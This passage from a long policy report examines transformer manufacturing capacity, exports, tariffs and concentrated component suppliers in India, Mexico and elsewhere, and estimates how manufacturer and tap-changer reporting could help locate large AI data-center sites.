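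The incumbents are spending much more per unit of capacity than the independent makers. Siemens Energy's plant will cost about Rs 690,000 per MVA, while Indo Tech has budgeted about Rs 140,000. Extending an existing site is cheaper than building a new one, and Indo Tech's transformers may be simpler, but a fivefold difference suggests that some of the independents' plans are optimistic. If the three independents added only half of what they plan and the incumbents added everything, each group would account for about half of the new capacity.

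A reporting regime limited to the incumbents would therefore cover between a third and a half of India's new capacity.

### Sales at home and abroad

Exports made up 33% of revenue at GE Vernova's Indian company in fiscal 2026 and 30% in the following quarter, according to *Quarter 1 Financial Year 2026-'27* (GE Vernova T&D India, 2026). They made up a larger share of new orders, at 46%. In an earlier year, exports were 28% of revenue, the company told shareholders at an annual meeting (GE Vernova T&D India, 2026).

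CG Power depends far less on foreign customers. Raghu and Oriel (2026), in *CG Power to up transformer capacity by 45,000 MVA by Dec*, report that exports were 5–6% of its consolidated sales in fiscal 2026, which works out at Rs 620–745 crore. GE Vernova's Indian company exported about Rs 550 crore in a single quarter, but much of its export business is in other equipment. Its foreign orders that quarter included instrument transformers (small devices for measuring voltage and current) and switchgear for Spain and Morocco.

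About 55% of TARIL's order book comes from utilities and 20% from contractors. Its finance chief described its exports as "very minimal", and its largest export order by mid-2025, from an energy company in Botswana, was worth only $16.65 million. Hitachi Energy's Indian company cited increased export momentum in its results for the quarter to September 2025 (Hitachi Energy, 2025), but did not say what share of its business was exports.

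Some small makers earn a much larger share of their sales abroad than the larger ones do. T&D India reports that Shilchar Technologies earned 48% of its fiscal 2026 sales from exports and will have a capacity of 14,000 MVA after an expansion due in April 2027. Danish Power (2025), which is expanding to about 11,000 MVA, expected exports to provide 8–10% of sales. An authority that approached only India's largest makers could miss companies with more experience of foreign buyers.

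### Orders from foreign data centers

Company announcements confirm at least one order of Indian power transformers for a foreign data center project. In January 2026, the American energy infrastructure company Tallgrass ordered Rs 900 crore ($99.2 million) worth of transformers from CG Power for a large site in the United States. It was the largest order CG had ever won and was worth more than all its exports in fiscal 2026. CG agreed to deliver the transformers over 12 to 20 months.

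CG did not publish the number or ratings of the transformers. At recent European prices, the order would total about 3 GVA, enough for two one-gigawatt campuses. The Indian maker TARIL's revenue in fiscal 2026 was about $8,000 per MVA, roughly a quarter of the European price, and at that rate the order would total about 12 GVA. An American buyer in a hurry probably paid closer to the European price.

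The terms of the sale limit what CG needs to know about the site. CG delivers the transformers alongside a ship in Mumbai, and Tallgrass is then responsible for shipping and import duties. The contract is with Tallgrass's logistics company, which may not run the data center. CG still has to know the voltages and other grid requirements, but its records might not contain the final address.

A second order is still under negotiation. Shareholders of GE Vernova's Indian company approved the supply of up to Rs 1,300 crore of equipment for an American data center through other companies in the group. GE Vernova T&D India (2026) announced a vote in April on transactions with GE Grid Solutions LLC, probably for this deal. By August the customer had moved the project to another state, where the grid used different voltages, so the equipment needed a new design. GE Vernova learned of the move before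 the customer had placed an order, which supports the idea that makers know a good deal about their customers' sites.

In April 2026, TARIL agreed to supply five transformers worth $16.26 million to a company called PDC AK LPIV, LLC by mid-2027, according to Power Peak Digest's *TARIL secures USD 16.26 million export transformer order* (2026). The transformers may be for a data center, but the announcement did not give their purpose.

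The documented total is one confirmed order, one under negotiation and one whose purpose is unknown. The real number could be higher because companies don't have to announce every sale. Kaul said CG had to report the Tallgrass order because of its size, and suggested that more business had followed.

### Limits on exports

India's own grid needs many of these transformers. The Central Electricity Authority estimates that transmission in India will require Rs 7.93 trillion (about $83 billion) of investment by 2035. GE Vernova's Indian company cites government estimates that AI, data centers and electric vehicles will together add about 30 GW to peak demand over the next five to six years. The company already supplies switchgear to hyperscale data centers in two Indian states, so AI campuses in India could also compete for transformers.

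TARIL's domestic orders can be much larger than its exports. In May 2026 the company won an order worth at least Rs 1,000 crore, more than six times the value of the PDC order, from Power Grid Corporation, the state-owned transmission company, according to Free Press Journal's *Transformers & Rectifiers Bags Ultra Mega Order from Power Grid Corporation*. In August it received its first order for a nuclear plant, for transformers to connect two 700 MW reactors, according to Business Standard's *TARIL enters nuclear power sector with first transformer order from NPCIL* (2026). TARIL is also turning away orders for delivery more than 24 months ahead.

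Winning customer approval takes longer. Kaul counted 478 utilities in the United States, each with its own timetable, and would not predict when CG might be able to sell to them. The largest hundred account for 70–75% of the total. Data center developers can decide faster, but CG had still spent two years pursuing them before Tallgrass placed its order, according to AlphaStreet's *CG Power and Industrial Solutions Ltd (CROMPGREAV) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). TARIL had an unresolved case with the World Bank in April 2026, which could make some foreign buyers more cautious.

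American tariffs raise the price but may not deter a developer in a hurry. The anti-dumping duties on Korean transformers don't apply to Indian ones, but when Tallgrass placed its order, the United States charged a 50% tariff on most Indian goods, a rate that later fell. On the full value of the order, that tariff would have added about $50 million. A gigawatt campus could lose as much from a few days' delay. A utility replacing an old transformer doesn't face such losses, so tariffs probably matter more for ordinary grid orders. CG held back some sales in its motor and railway division because of tariffs.

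Imported parts set a minimum delivery time. CG told analysts on a call that it could build transformers for American customers in under a year, but that some components from Germany, including bushings and apparently tap changers, take 9 to 12 months to arrive. One of the analysts understood that Korean makers could deliver complete transformers in about 10 months.

India also imports most of its grain-oriented electrical steel, as do many other transformer-making countries. TARIL has bought a plant that processes this steel for its cores, which gives it more control over cutting and scheduling but doesn't secure its supply of the steel itself.

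### Conditions for a larger export role

India would become an important outside source if its independent makers added capacity faster than the domestic grid could absorb it. CG, TARIL and Indo Tech plan to raise their combined capacity from 129,000 to as much as 245,000 MVA a year by March 2029, an increase of up to 90%. Sandeep Zanzaria, the head of GE Vernova's Indian company, expected the market for competitively awarded transmission projects to grow by at most 6–7% in fiscal 2027. One slow year doesn't show that demand will stay weak, since the country's long-term plans are large, but a few such years would leave these companies with a lot of unused capacity. India has also readmitted four Chinese suppliers of grid equipment, which could make domestic orders harder to win.

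Rede and Jain report in *CG Power eyes larger share of exports in revenue pie ahead* that CG's exports rose by 20–25% in April to September 2025, and that a company official said it would use its added capacity to focus more on foreign customers. Quartr's *CG Power & Industrial Solutions (CGPOWER) Q2 25/26 earnings summary* gives an export target of 35–40% of revenue from the new transformer capacity. If the same share of the new plant's output went abroad, CG would export 16 to 18 GVA a year from it, enough for ten to twelve one-gigawatt campuses and about a tenth of what the United States used in 2023 in units of 60 MVA and above.

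American policy toward China could speed this up. Shares in CG Power and in the Indian subsidiaries of GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy rose after the United States restricted Chinese-linked grid equipment in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Transformer Stocks Rise*. Investors evidently expected both local and foreign-owned makers to gain. A monitoring regime made up of incumbent manufacturers would cover more transformers if GE Vernova's Indian factory replaced a Chinese supplier, but not if CG did.

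New factories take years to build, so any large rise in independent exports before 2029 would probably come from CG and TARIL, which are already expanding. Indo Tech would probably follow later.

The United States has less influence over these companies than over HD Hyundai Electric, which depends heavily on American customers. CG could lose its American customers and still have a full order book. The Indian government has jurisdiction over every transformer factory in the country, including those with foreign owners. If India joined a reporting regime, the difference between local and foreign-owned makers would matter much less.

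## Foreign-owned plants in Mexico and other countries

A country can export more transformers without adding an independent maker if incumbents own its factories. This is partly the case in Mexico. The incumbent GE Vernova has fully owned Prolec GE, Mexico's best-known maker of power transformers, since February 2026, so an agreement with GE Vernova could cover Prolec GE's sales. The Brazilian group WEG, an independent maker, also builds power transformers in Mexico and would need its own agreement.

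### Small units in Mexico's exports

Mexico supplied about a third of American transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, but that figure includes small units, in which Mexico is especially strong. In 2022 it exported $416 million of liquid-filled units up to 650 kVA (0.65 MVA), or 18.2% of the world total, according to the Mexican Ministry of Economy's *Liquid Dielectric Transformers, Power <= 650 Kva*. It also exported $424 million of dry-type units between 16 and 500 kVA, or 28.4% of the world total, according to the ministry's *Dry Transformers Power > 16 Kva but <= 500 Kva*. A 300 MVA transformer has more than 460 times the capacity of the largest unit in either category.

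Two recent Mexican factories make only small transformers and could not supply the main transformers of an AI campus. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Reynosa, near the Texas border, as part of a North American expansion (Hitachi Energy, 2024). It is spending $70 million there to make single-phase pad-mounted transformers, the ground-level metal cabinets that supply a few homes each, according to the American Public Power Association. Prolec GE put $85 million into a second plant for the same product, in Monterrey, that was due for completion in June 2025 and could double its Mexican output of these units, according to RTTNews' *Prolec GE invests addl 85 mln to support demand*.

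### Power transformer plants by owner

Prolec GE's Monterrey operation has the strongest published capability. Prolec's catalog lists autotransformers (in which the two voltages share part of one winding) of up to 1,000 MVA and 550 kV, and other substation transformers of up to 500 MVA at the same voltage. Either range would cover the 300 MVA units estimated for a gigawatt campus, on a 345 or 500 kV line.

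WEG makes transformers at Huehuetoca and power transformers at Tizayuca, two towns north of Mexico City, according to Mexico News Daily (2025). It opened a transformer plant beside its motor factory in 2010. The company designed that plant to build 22 power transformers a month and equipped it to test units of up to 300 MVA, according to Engineering Specifier's *WEG Further Expands Global Transformer Manufacturing Capability*. The MVA figure alone doesn't show that the plant could test a unit for a 345 kV line. More recently, WEG planned to spend about $61 million on making wire for its transformers and motors at Atotonilco de Tula, according to Mexico Now's *WEG to expand its business in Mexico and Brazil*.

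Siemens has exported power transformers from Mexico, but it is unclear how large a transformer its successor, Siemens Energy, can build there now. Virginia Transformer, an independent American manufacturer, has a factory in Chihuahua. The company sells large power transformers but may build the biggest ones at its American plants.

| Owner | Type | Transformers built in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova (Prolec GE) | Incumbent | Up to 1,000 MVA and 550 kV, and small units |
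| Siemens Energy | Incumbent | Power transformers, top rating unclear |
| Hitachi Energy | Incumbent | Small distribution units at Reynosa |
| WEG | Independent | Power transformers, with tests for up to 300 MVA |
| Virginia Transformer | Independent | Power transformers, top rating unclear |

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) forecast that manufacturers would add power transformer capacity in Mexico, the United States and Korea between 2024 and 2026. There should be enough demand for the new capacity, since Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American market was 15% short of power transformers in 2026. The new restrictions on Chinese equipment also give data center developers another reason to consider buying from Mexico.

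### The Prolec GE purchase

Prolec began operations in Mexico City in 1969 and moved to the Monterrey area in 1976, according to Prolec's *Prolec Monterrey*. In 1995 its owner, the Mexican group Xignux, formed a joint venture with General Electric to make power transformers. The venture added distribution transformers the next year and extra-high-voltage units in 2007. It bought plants in Shreveport, Louisiana, and Canoas, Brazil, in 2020, and the Waukesha transformer business in the United States in 2021.

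GE Vernova, which inherited General Electric's half of Prolec GE, agreed in October 2025 to buy the other half from Xignux for $5.275 billion. The sale was reportedly the largest private transaction in Mexico's history, according to Sidley (2025), the law firm that advised Xignux. When it closed on February 2, 2026, Prolec GE had about 10,000 employees and seven plants in the Americas, five of them in the United States, according to GE Vernova (2026). The other two are presumably the plants in Monterrey and Canoas.

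The purchase settled how to classify Prolec GE. GE Vernova, an incumbent, had owned half of the company without controlling it, and its accounts treated Prolec GE as an unconsolidated joint venture. This normally means that the parent records its share of the venture's profit but doesn't include the venture's sales in its own. A reporting agreement with GE Vernova might therefore have left out Prolec GE's orders, or needed Xignux's consent to include them. GE Vernova can now include them on its own, subject to local law.

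The purchase could change coverage substantially even though no factory moved. Suppose the incumbents' other plants have 30% of capable capacity, Prolec GE has 10%, and independent makers have 60%. If a regime limited to the incumbents would not have covered the joint venture, the purchase raises its coverage from 30% to 40%. If Prolec GE then expands its capacity by half, coverage rises to 45 ÷ 105 ≈ 43%. If independent makers add that much capacity instead, coverage falls to 40 ÷ 105 ≈ 38%.

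Combining Prolec GE with GE Vernova's other plants also increases market concentration. If Prolec GE had 10% of the market and the other plants had 8%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 points. The actual change would be somewhat smaller because the two companies were already close partners.

Ownership in Mexico therefore became more concentrated as production there grew, though the clearest growth at Prolec GE was in pad-mounted units. For larger units, Prolec GE invested in the United States, where a $140 million factory in Goldsboro, North Carolina, will add about 200 medium power transformers a year, according to Prolec GE (2025). The purchase also covers that factory.

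A company other than the incumbents could have bought the venture. In 2013 the press reported that the Chinese manufacturer China XD was in talks to buy it. A regime that lists plants by owner would need to update its list after every such sale.

### American tariffs on Mexican transformers

Tariffs gave Mexican plants a clear advantage in 2025, but that advantage is now much smaller for large transformers. The main tariffs come from Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. From August 18, 2025, the United States charged 50% on the value of foreign steel and aluminum in imported transformers, even if the goods had previously been exempt under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), according to tEDmag's *Trump Administration Increases Tariffs on Certain Transformers*. The rest of a qualifying Mexican transformer's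 value still entered duty-free, while importers of transformers from most other countries paid a general tariff on that part.

For example, a $10 million transformer might contain $3 million of foreign steel and aluminum. Under the 2025 rules, the importer of a qualifying Mexican unit owed 50% of that $3 million, or $1.5 million. If the unit came from a country subject to a 15% general tariff, the importer also owed 15% of the remaining $7 million, for a total of $2.55 million. At a general tariff of 50%, which applied to many Brazilian goods, the total was $5 million.

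WEG responded to the tariffs on Brazil by planning to serve American customers from Mexico and India, while its Brazilian factories took over some of those countries' other orders. The plan covered the company's products in general. Because WEG already had the factories, it could move production in a few months, much faster than a company could build a new plant. An authority that tracked only Brazilian exports would have seen sales to the United States fall and might have missed that WEG was still supplying the same customers.

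In April 2026, the US government began to charge metals tariffs on a product's full value. The rate for grid equipment is 15% until the end of 2027 and 25% from January 2028, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs* (2026). The Federal Register's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026) lists liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA among the products with the temporary 15% rate. The proclamation also has a special rule that taxes only the non-American content of Mexican and Canadian goods, but it applies to a separate list of machinery that does not include these transformers. The tariff on the $10 million unit in the example is now $1.5 million, whether the unit comes from Mexico or Brazil.

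The 10% tariff that the United States introduced in July 2026 under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, also gives no advantage to large Mexican transformers. Qualifying Mexican goods are exempt, according to Holland & Knight (2026). But goods that already pay a Section 232 tariff are exempt whatever their origin, according to Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker*, so large transformers from other countries are exempt too.

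Mexican plants keep an advantage over Korean makers whose anti-dumping rate is above zero, because those duties are added to the metals tariff. Mexican plants may also find it easier to buy American metal. The tariff on a transformer is only 10% if American steel, aluminum and copper make up at least 85% of the weight of those metals in it. Suppose a large unit has a 100-tonne steel core, 60 tonnes of other steel and 40 tonnes of copper. Using only American steel would bring the share to 80%, so the maker would also need at least 10 tonnes of American copper. For a 300 MVA unit at recent European prices, the lower rate saves about $0.5 million today and would save about $1.5 million from 2028.

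Like the duties on Korean transformers, the 15% tariff is unlikely to deter a data center developer who needs transformers quickly. It matters more to a manufacturer deciding where to build a plant, since a plant in the United States avoids the tariff on finished transformers. The earlier rules also encouraged manufacturers to split up production. Manufacturers imported more finished cores from Mexico and Canada, and monthly core imports rose from $10 million in 2018 to over $40 million in 2025, according to EEPower.

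### The 2026 review of the trade agreement

USMCA requires its members to hold a joint review after six years. At the review on July 1, 2026, Mexico and Canada agreed to extend the agreement for 16 years, but the United States declined to renew it in its current form. The agreement stays in force until July 2036, with a review every year unless all three countries agree to extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Their leaders can still confirm the extension in writing at any time, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). Any member can also withdraw with six months' notice.

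Chatham House's *US refusal to renew USMCA trade deal brings uncertainty for Mexico* (2026) argues that the most important outcome is that the treaty remains in place during negotiations. This is reassuring for existing plants, because exporters have come to depend on the agreement. Brookings' *USMCA has strengthened economic integration in North America* (2026) reports that the share of Mexican and Canadian exports complying with the agreement's rules rose from less than half to almost 80% in 2025. The outlook is less reassuring for a new transformer factory, which would have at most seven years before the agreement expired if it opened in 2029.

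The United States, Mexico and Canada had still not renewed the USMCA by mid-November, when Mexico and Canada were pressing for an extension, according to *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026). Renewal wouldn't necessarily lower the tariff on large transformers, because that tariff falls under Section 232, which is separate from the agreement. Mexico has also been negotiating over steel and aluminum tariffs, but President Claudia Sheinbaum said in late October that there was no deal yet, according to *Mexico working on trade talks ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (Xinhua, 2026).

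The uncertainty probably favors companies that already have factories in several countries. WEG or GE Vernova can move orders between Mexico, Brazil and the United States as the rules change, while a new independent maker with one Mexican plant could not.

### Expansions in Canada, Brazil and Colombia

Hitachi Energy accounts for most of the documented new investment elsewhere in the Americas. A C$270 million expansion of its factory in Varennes, Quebec, will nearly triple the plant's output of large power transformers, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. In Brazil, the company is enlarging its Guarulhos factory and building a new one by 2028 for a combined total of more than $200 million, according to Industrial News' *Hitachi Energy invests $200m in Brazilian transformer operations*. In March 2026 it added $70 million for the Brazilian sites of Guarulhos and Pindamonhangaba and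 $80 million for Dosquebradas, Colombia (Hitachi Energy, 2026). It intends the Latin American plants to supply Europe and other markets as well as the Americas.

| Location | Owner | Type | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varennes, Canada | Hitachi Energy | Incumbent | C$270 million, or about US$195 million |
| Guarulhos and a new site, Brazil | Hitachi Energy | Incumbent | Over $200 million |
| Guarulhos and Pindamonhangaba, Brazil | Hitachi Energy | Incumbent | $70 million more |
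| Dosquebradas, Colombia | Hitachi Energy | Incumbent | $80 million |
| Itajaí and Guaramirim, Brazil | WEG | Independent | About $60 million |

Hitachi Energy's projects come to about $545 million, or 90% of the total. Spending is a poor measure of capacity. In India, for example, one incumbent's plant costs about five times as much per MVA as an independent maker's expansion. But even if WEG added five times as much capacity per dollar as Hitachi Energy, Hitachi Energy would still account for nearly two-thirds of the new capacity in the table. In India, by contrast, independent makers plan about two-thirds of the additions.

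WEG is the only independent maker in this group with clear evidence of building large units. In February 2026 it announced that it was supplying three 500 MVA transformers for a Brazilian project connecting a 440 kV line to a 525 kV system. A company that can build those can build transformers for a gigawatt campus, at least in Brazil. WEG's Itajaí and Guaramirim expansions are meant mainly for Brazilian demand, so they may add little to exports.

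### Reporting through head offices

A group-wide agreement works only if the head office can get the relevant records from its factories. Full ownership makes this much easier. Prolec GE's plants sell under the GE Vernova name, and its chief executive, Ricardo Suarez, now reports to the head of GE Vernova's electrification business. GE Vernova has to include the plants' revenue in its audited accounts, so a local manager would struggle to hide a $10 million transformer from the head office. American courts can generally order a company to produce documents it controls at a foreign subsidiary, although local secrecy or privacy laws may obstruct this.

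Head offices already compile some of the information an authority would want. Rallies' investment summary *GE Vernova Finalizes $5.28B Prolec GE Buyout to Accelerate Electrification Growth* reports that GE Vernova's direct orders from data centers more than tripled in 2025 to over $2 billion. If the figure is right, the company can identify these customers across several businesses. The figure covers only direct orders, however, and a transformer that a utility buys for a data center would probably count as a utility order.

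The delivery address, drawings and test reports are more likely to be in the factory's project files than in the group's accounts. Which of these records the authority receives could matter as much as coverage. The earlier estimate was that coverage of 0.7 would reveal about half of the sites with non-evasive buyers, assuming an 80% chance that a report leads to the right site. If head offices pass on only a customer's name and an amount, that chance might fall to 50%, and the authority would find about 32% of those sites at the same coverage. Even with full coverage, it would find only 45%. An agreement should therefore require the factory's own record of each unit, with its serial number, ratings, buyer and destination.

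Serial numbers would also prevent double counting. GE Vernova's Indian company, for example, planned to supply an American data center through other companies in the group, so one transformer could appear once as an internal sale and again as a sale to the customer.

Some factories will not know who the final buyer is, because the sale goes through a broker. Patrick Tarver, who owns the broker Bolt Electrical, told POWER that he acts as a middleman for transformer companies in the United States, Mexico and elsewhere. He adds 12–15% to the factory's price and says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. Brokers sell for ordinary commercial reasons, but a buyer could also use one to stay hidden. On the main transformers for a gigawatt campus, Tarver's margin would be $5–8 million, which is little to pay for secrecy. The factory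 would still need the site's voltages and often its address, but it might otherwise know only the broker and a port or rail yard. A reporting rule would therefore have to cover resellers too.

Head-office agreements could also work for independent makers with plants in several countries. One with WEG could cover its factories in Mexico, Brazil and the United States. The American government has some influence over the company, which is spending $77 million to raise output at its Missouri transformer plant by half. WEG's American managing director, Peter Barry, told Reuters that the plant's work would increasingly be for data centers and AI (Teixeira).

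## Parts that new makers buy from a few suppliers

A company that opens a transformer factory has to buy some parts that few companies make well. India's CG Power waits 9 to 12 months for components from Germany, and its Korean and Turkish competitors probably use some of the same suppliers. An authority could also ask those suppliers for their sales records, to learn of transformers from makers that don't report. Tap changers are the best part to track this way, because three companies earn more than four-fifths of worldwide tap-changer revenue. But a tap-changer supplier normally sells to the transformer factory and may never learn where the finished transformer goes, so the transformer maker's records remain the better source.

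Final assembly can spread to many countries while a few specialized inputs still come from the same suppliers, as lithography machines do in chipmaking. This is the argument for monitoring those suppliers, and it holds for a part if every large transformer needs it, few firms make an acceptable version, and an order for it can be matched to one particular transformer.

### Grain-oriented electrical steel

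Nearly every large transformer has a core of this steel, which accounts for more than 20% of the unit's cost, according to the IEA. Using amorphous metal instead cuts standby losses, but the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026) notes that it also makes a transformer larger and heavier. This is a serious drawback because large transformers already need a heavy-haul convoy to move them.

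China is the largest producer, but estimates of its share vary widely. The IEA puts it at about a third of world output. An expert quoted in Fastmarkets' *China electrical steel poised for green boost, but experts warn against overcapacity* put it at 56% in 2023, or 620,000 tonnes, of which Baosteel made 500,000. Figures in Mysteel's *Will China's high-end silicon steel enter 'Red Ocean' competition?* imply that China produced 2.9 million tonnes in 2024, so the Fastmarkets total probably covers only the better grades. If so, Baosteel has about 45% of the world market for those grades, which alone adds about 2,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

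Ordinary grades are much easier to find. Mysteel expected Chinese capacity to grow from 3 million tonnes at the end of 2024 to 4.2 million by 2026, and warned of oversupply. SMM's *High-end High-Induction Grain-Oriented Steel Expected to Maintain Stable and Improving Trend* reports that ordinary grades were plentiful in China in the first half of 2026, while high-end ones stayed scarce.

A buyer who is in a hurry or has something to hide could accept an ordinary grade of core steel. The Chinese core maker PTTX offers steel that loses at most 0.64 watts per kilogram, according to Transformers Magazine's *PTTX's transformer core manufacturing base in Turkey is set to commence operations*. A 100-tonne core of this steel would lose about 64 kW, while an ordinary grade might lose 1.2 watts per kilogram, or 120 kW. For five transformers, the difference would be 280 kW, less than 0.03% of a gigawatt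 campus's consumption.

Steel orders also provide very little information about sites. Makers buy steel in coils, often for many transformers at once, and the seller may not know whether a coil will end up in one large core or in hundreds of small ones. A campus with five 300 MVA transformers would need roughly 500 tonnes, less than a thousandth of what China exported in 2024. SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel* (2025) puts those exports at 666,300 tonnes, about 35% more than the year before.

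SMM lists India, Mexico, Turkey and South Korea among the main destinations for these exports in 2025. Korean makers also have a large domestic supplier, POSCO. MarketPublishers' *Global Grain Oriented Electrical Steel Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) includes it among the major producers. In India, a joint venture between the local steelmaker JSW and Japan's JFE is expanding, which will bring JFE's capacity in the country to 350,000 tonnes a year. This will reduce India's dependence on imports, though JFE will still part-own the main local source. Turkey appears to have no mill that makes this steel.

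### The PTTX plant in Bursa

In June 2026, PTTX announced that its new factory in Bursa, in northwestern Turkey, had produced its first transformer cores, according to CWIEME Berlin's *PTTX Türkiye reaches milestone with launch of transformer core manufacturing* (2026). The factory is Chinese-owned. PTTX is the trade name of Wuxi Putian Iron Core, founded in 2004, according to CWIEME Berlin's *Wuxi Putian Iron Core Co., Ltd*. Managers from its headquarters in Wuxi, China, support the Bursa operation. The company's announcements mention no Turkish partner.

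The factory covers about 24,000 square meters and can make cores for power and distribution transformers of every voltage. PTTX hasn't announced the factory's capacity. In China the group can make 150,000 tonnes of cores a year, and its mill in Anhui province produces 300,000 tonnes of the steel, according to *The energy of craftsmanship* (Maschietto, 2023). The Bursa plant probably uses steel from that mill, so it moves the cutting and stacking to Turkey without giving Turkish makers an independent source of steel. Japan's Toyota Tsusho had earlier set up an electrical steel processing company in Bursa, which was due to start production in 2015, according to SteelOrbis' *Toyota Tsusho opens electrical steel sheet processing company in Turkey*.

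A finished core is more informative than a coil of steel, because it fits only one transformer design. Its weight also roughly indicates the transformer's rating, because core weight grows approximately with the three-quarter power of capacity. If a 300 MVA core weighs 100 tonnes, a 150 MVA core weighs about 60. If Turkish makers bought their largest cores from PTTX, PTTX's records in Bursa would list many of the large transformers they were building, and the Turkish government could demand those records without asking China. A maker that wanted to keep its orders private could still cut and stack its own cores, as many already do.

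### Pressboard

Pressboard is a stiff board of compressed wood pulp found in nearly every large oil-filled transformer. Makers use it for the cylinders and spacers in the windings and for the rings that clamp the coils. It soaks up oil, and the two together withstand much higher voltages than oil alone.

Weidmann of Switzerland is the best-known supplier of pressboard, and Hitachi Energy also makes it. Company market shares don't appear to be public, so it is hard to say whether pressboard supply is more concentrated than transformer supply. India has its own pressboard mills. It is less clear where Korean and Turkish transformer makers get their pressboard.

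Pressboard, like steel, may leave the mill as plain sheets that could go into any transformer. Some makers instead order a kit of parts cut to their drawings. The kit's seller knows the dimensions of the windings, from which an engineer could estimate the transformer's voltage and rating, but does not need to know who the transformer is for. A maker can keep these dimensions from the supplier by cutting the sheets itself.

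### High-voltage bushings

A bushing carries a winding's current out through the wall of the transformer's grounded steel tank. Inside a high-voltage bushing, thin conducting layers spread the voltage evenly so that it doesn't break down the insulation at one point. Every large transformer with overhead connections needs bushings. A three-phase transformer needs at least three on its high-voltage side, so a campus with five of these transformers needs at least fifteen.

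Hitachi Energy is a major supplier of bushings. In April 2026 it opened a parts factory in Dilovası, near Istanbul, to replace an older one, according to Transformer Technology's *Hitachi Energy Expands Manufacturing Footprint With Turkey Factory Opening* (2026). The factory makes porcelain and silicone bushings for customers in Turkey, the Middle East, Africa and India, and the company lists data centers among the uses. Turkish transformer makers can therefore buy bushings locally, but from a factory owned by an established transformer maker. In India, CG Power imports bushings from Germany, while the state-owned BHEL makes some of its own. Reliable market shares for bushings do not seem to be public, and probably far fewer suppliers make them for the highest voltages than for lower ones.

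Bushings are more standardized than tap changers. A 300 MVA transformer carries 300,000 ÷ (√3 × 345) ≈ 500 amperes on its 345 kV side. A buyer would typically choose a standard bushing with a much higher current rating, and the same model could suit a transformer twice as large. The bushings on the 34.5 kV side carry ten times the current, so their rating somewhat narrows the range of possible transformer sizes. Utilities also keep spare bushings because old ones fail, so an authority would have to separate many replacement orders from those for new transformers.

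### Tap changers

A tap changer adjusts a transformer's voltage by switching between connection points on a winding, which changes the number of turns in use. It is the only major part that moves in normal operation. Tap changers cause about 25–30% of transformer failures, so buyers are cautious about unfamiliar brands.

The best public figures come from *Industry Overview* (2026), a chapter in the Hong Kong listing application of the Chinese tap-changer maker Huaming Power Equipment. Huaming paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for the data, so the figures warrant some caution. The chapter does not name the two largest foreign suppliers, but the one it describes as a private company in Regensburg must be Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, and the one it describes as a Zurich-based subsidiary of a Japanese group must be Hitachi Energy.

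| Supplier | Headquarters | Share of world revenue in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen | Germany | 50.2% |
| Huaming | China | 17.9% |
| Hitachi Energy | Switzerland | 14.4% |
| All others | | 17.5% |

The three named suppliers alone give a concentration index of about 3,050, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. New competitors face long delays because qualifying a tap changer can take up to 300,000 switching operations over as much as a year. A transformer maker that changes supplier usually has to redesign and retest the transformer.

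A different company, Huaming, sells the most units. According to the *Summary* of the same application, it sold 57.3% of the world's tap changers for voltages below 500 kV in 2024, and 80% of those sold in China. World sales were about 44,100 units. If nearly all of them were for voltages below 500 kV, Huaming earned an average of about $10,000 per unit, including servicing, and everyone else about $60,000. Most of its tap changers must therefore go into fairly small transformers, and its share of the market for tap changers in 300 MVA transformers is probably much lower than 57.3%. But it can also supply the top of the market, since one of its new models went into service on an 800 kV direct-current line in China in 2025.

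Turkish makers can buy from a Huaming plant that has operated in Turkey since 2016. Huaming owns 98.32% of its Turkish subsidiary, according to Huaming Power Equipment's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*. Hitachi Energy's Dilovası factory makes only de-energized tap changers, which operators can adjust only when the transformer is off. India has a domestic manufacturer, CTR of Pune, but makers with foreign customers may prefer a German product those customers already know. It is harder to establish who supplies Korean makers, but given the market shares, these makers very probably buy from at least one of the big three.

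A large transformer can work without an on-load tap changer, and only about 72% of new installations in 2024 included one. A data center could choose a de-energized tap changer instead and correct its voltage with other equipment. This would be awkward for an AI campus, whose power consumption can swing quickly, but an owner with a strong reason to avoid tap-changer suppliers might accept it.

An order for a tap changer reveals a good deal about the transformer, because the supplier needs much of the design to match the tap changer to the windings, insulation, oil system and controls. A 345 kV tap changer with a limit of 600 amperes suggests a transformer of up to about 360 MVA. Reporting only tap changers above a certain voltage and current would keep most of the 44,100 units out of the authority's files.

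### What a parts supplier knows about the site

Huaming's customers are mainly transformer manufacturers and power companies. When a power company buys a replacement tap changer, the supplier may well know which substation it is for, but the substation is usually an old one. When a manufacturer buys a tap changer for a new transformer, the order may contain only a project number and the factory's address.

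A supplier can learn where its tap changer was installed when its engineers visit the substation to service it, even if its sales staff never knew. Suppliers send spare parts, overhaul worn switches and sell online monitoring, and after-sales work brought in about 12% of tap-changer revenue in 2024. But modern vacuum tap changers can run for many years before an overhaul, and an owner hiding a site could train its own staff to service them. Like old sales records, service records would be more useful for sites that are already running when an agreement starts.

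Parts orders also give less warning than transformer orders, since CG's German components take only about a year to arrive. A maker with a long queue may order the tap changer only after construction at the site is visible from above.

### The gain from adding tap-changer reports

Suppose Reinhausen and Hitachi Energy both reported their sales. Let u be the share of suitable tap changers that reporting suppliers provide, and m the chance that their report leads to the site when the transformer maker doesn't report. The share of undeclared sites that buy large enough transformers (a), the chance that a maker's report leads to the site (b) and the coverage of transformer makers (c) are as before. The chance of finding a site whose buyer uses one maker and isn't evasive becomes

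P = a × [c × b + (1 − c) × u × m]

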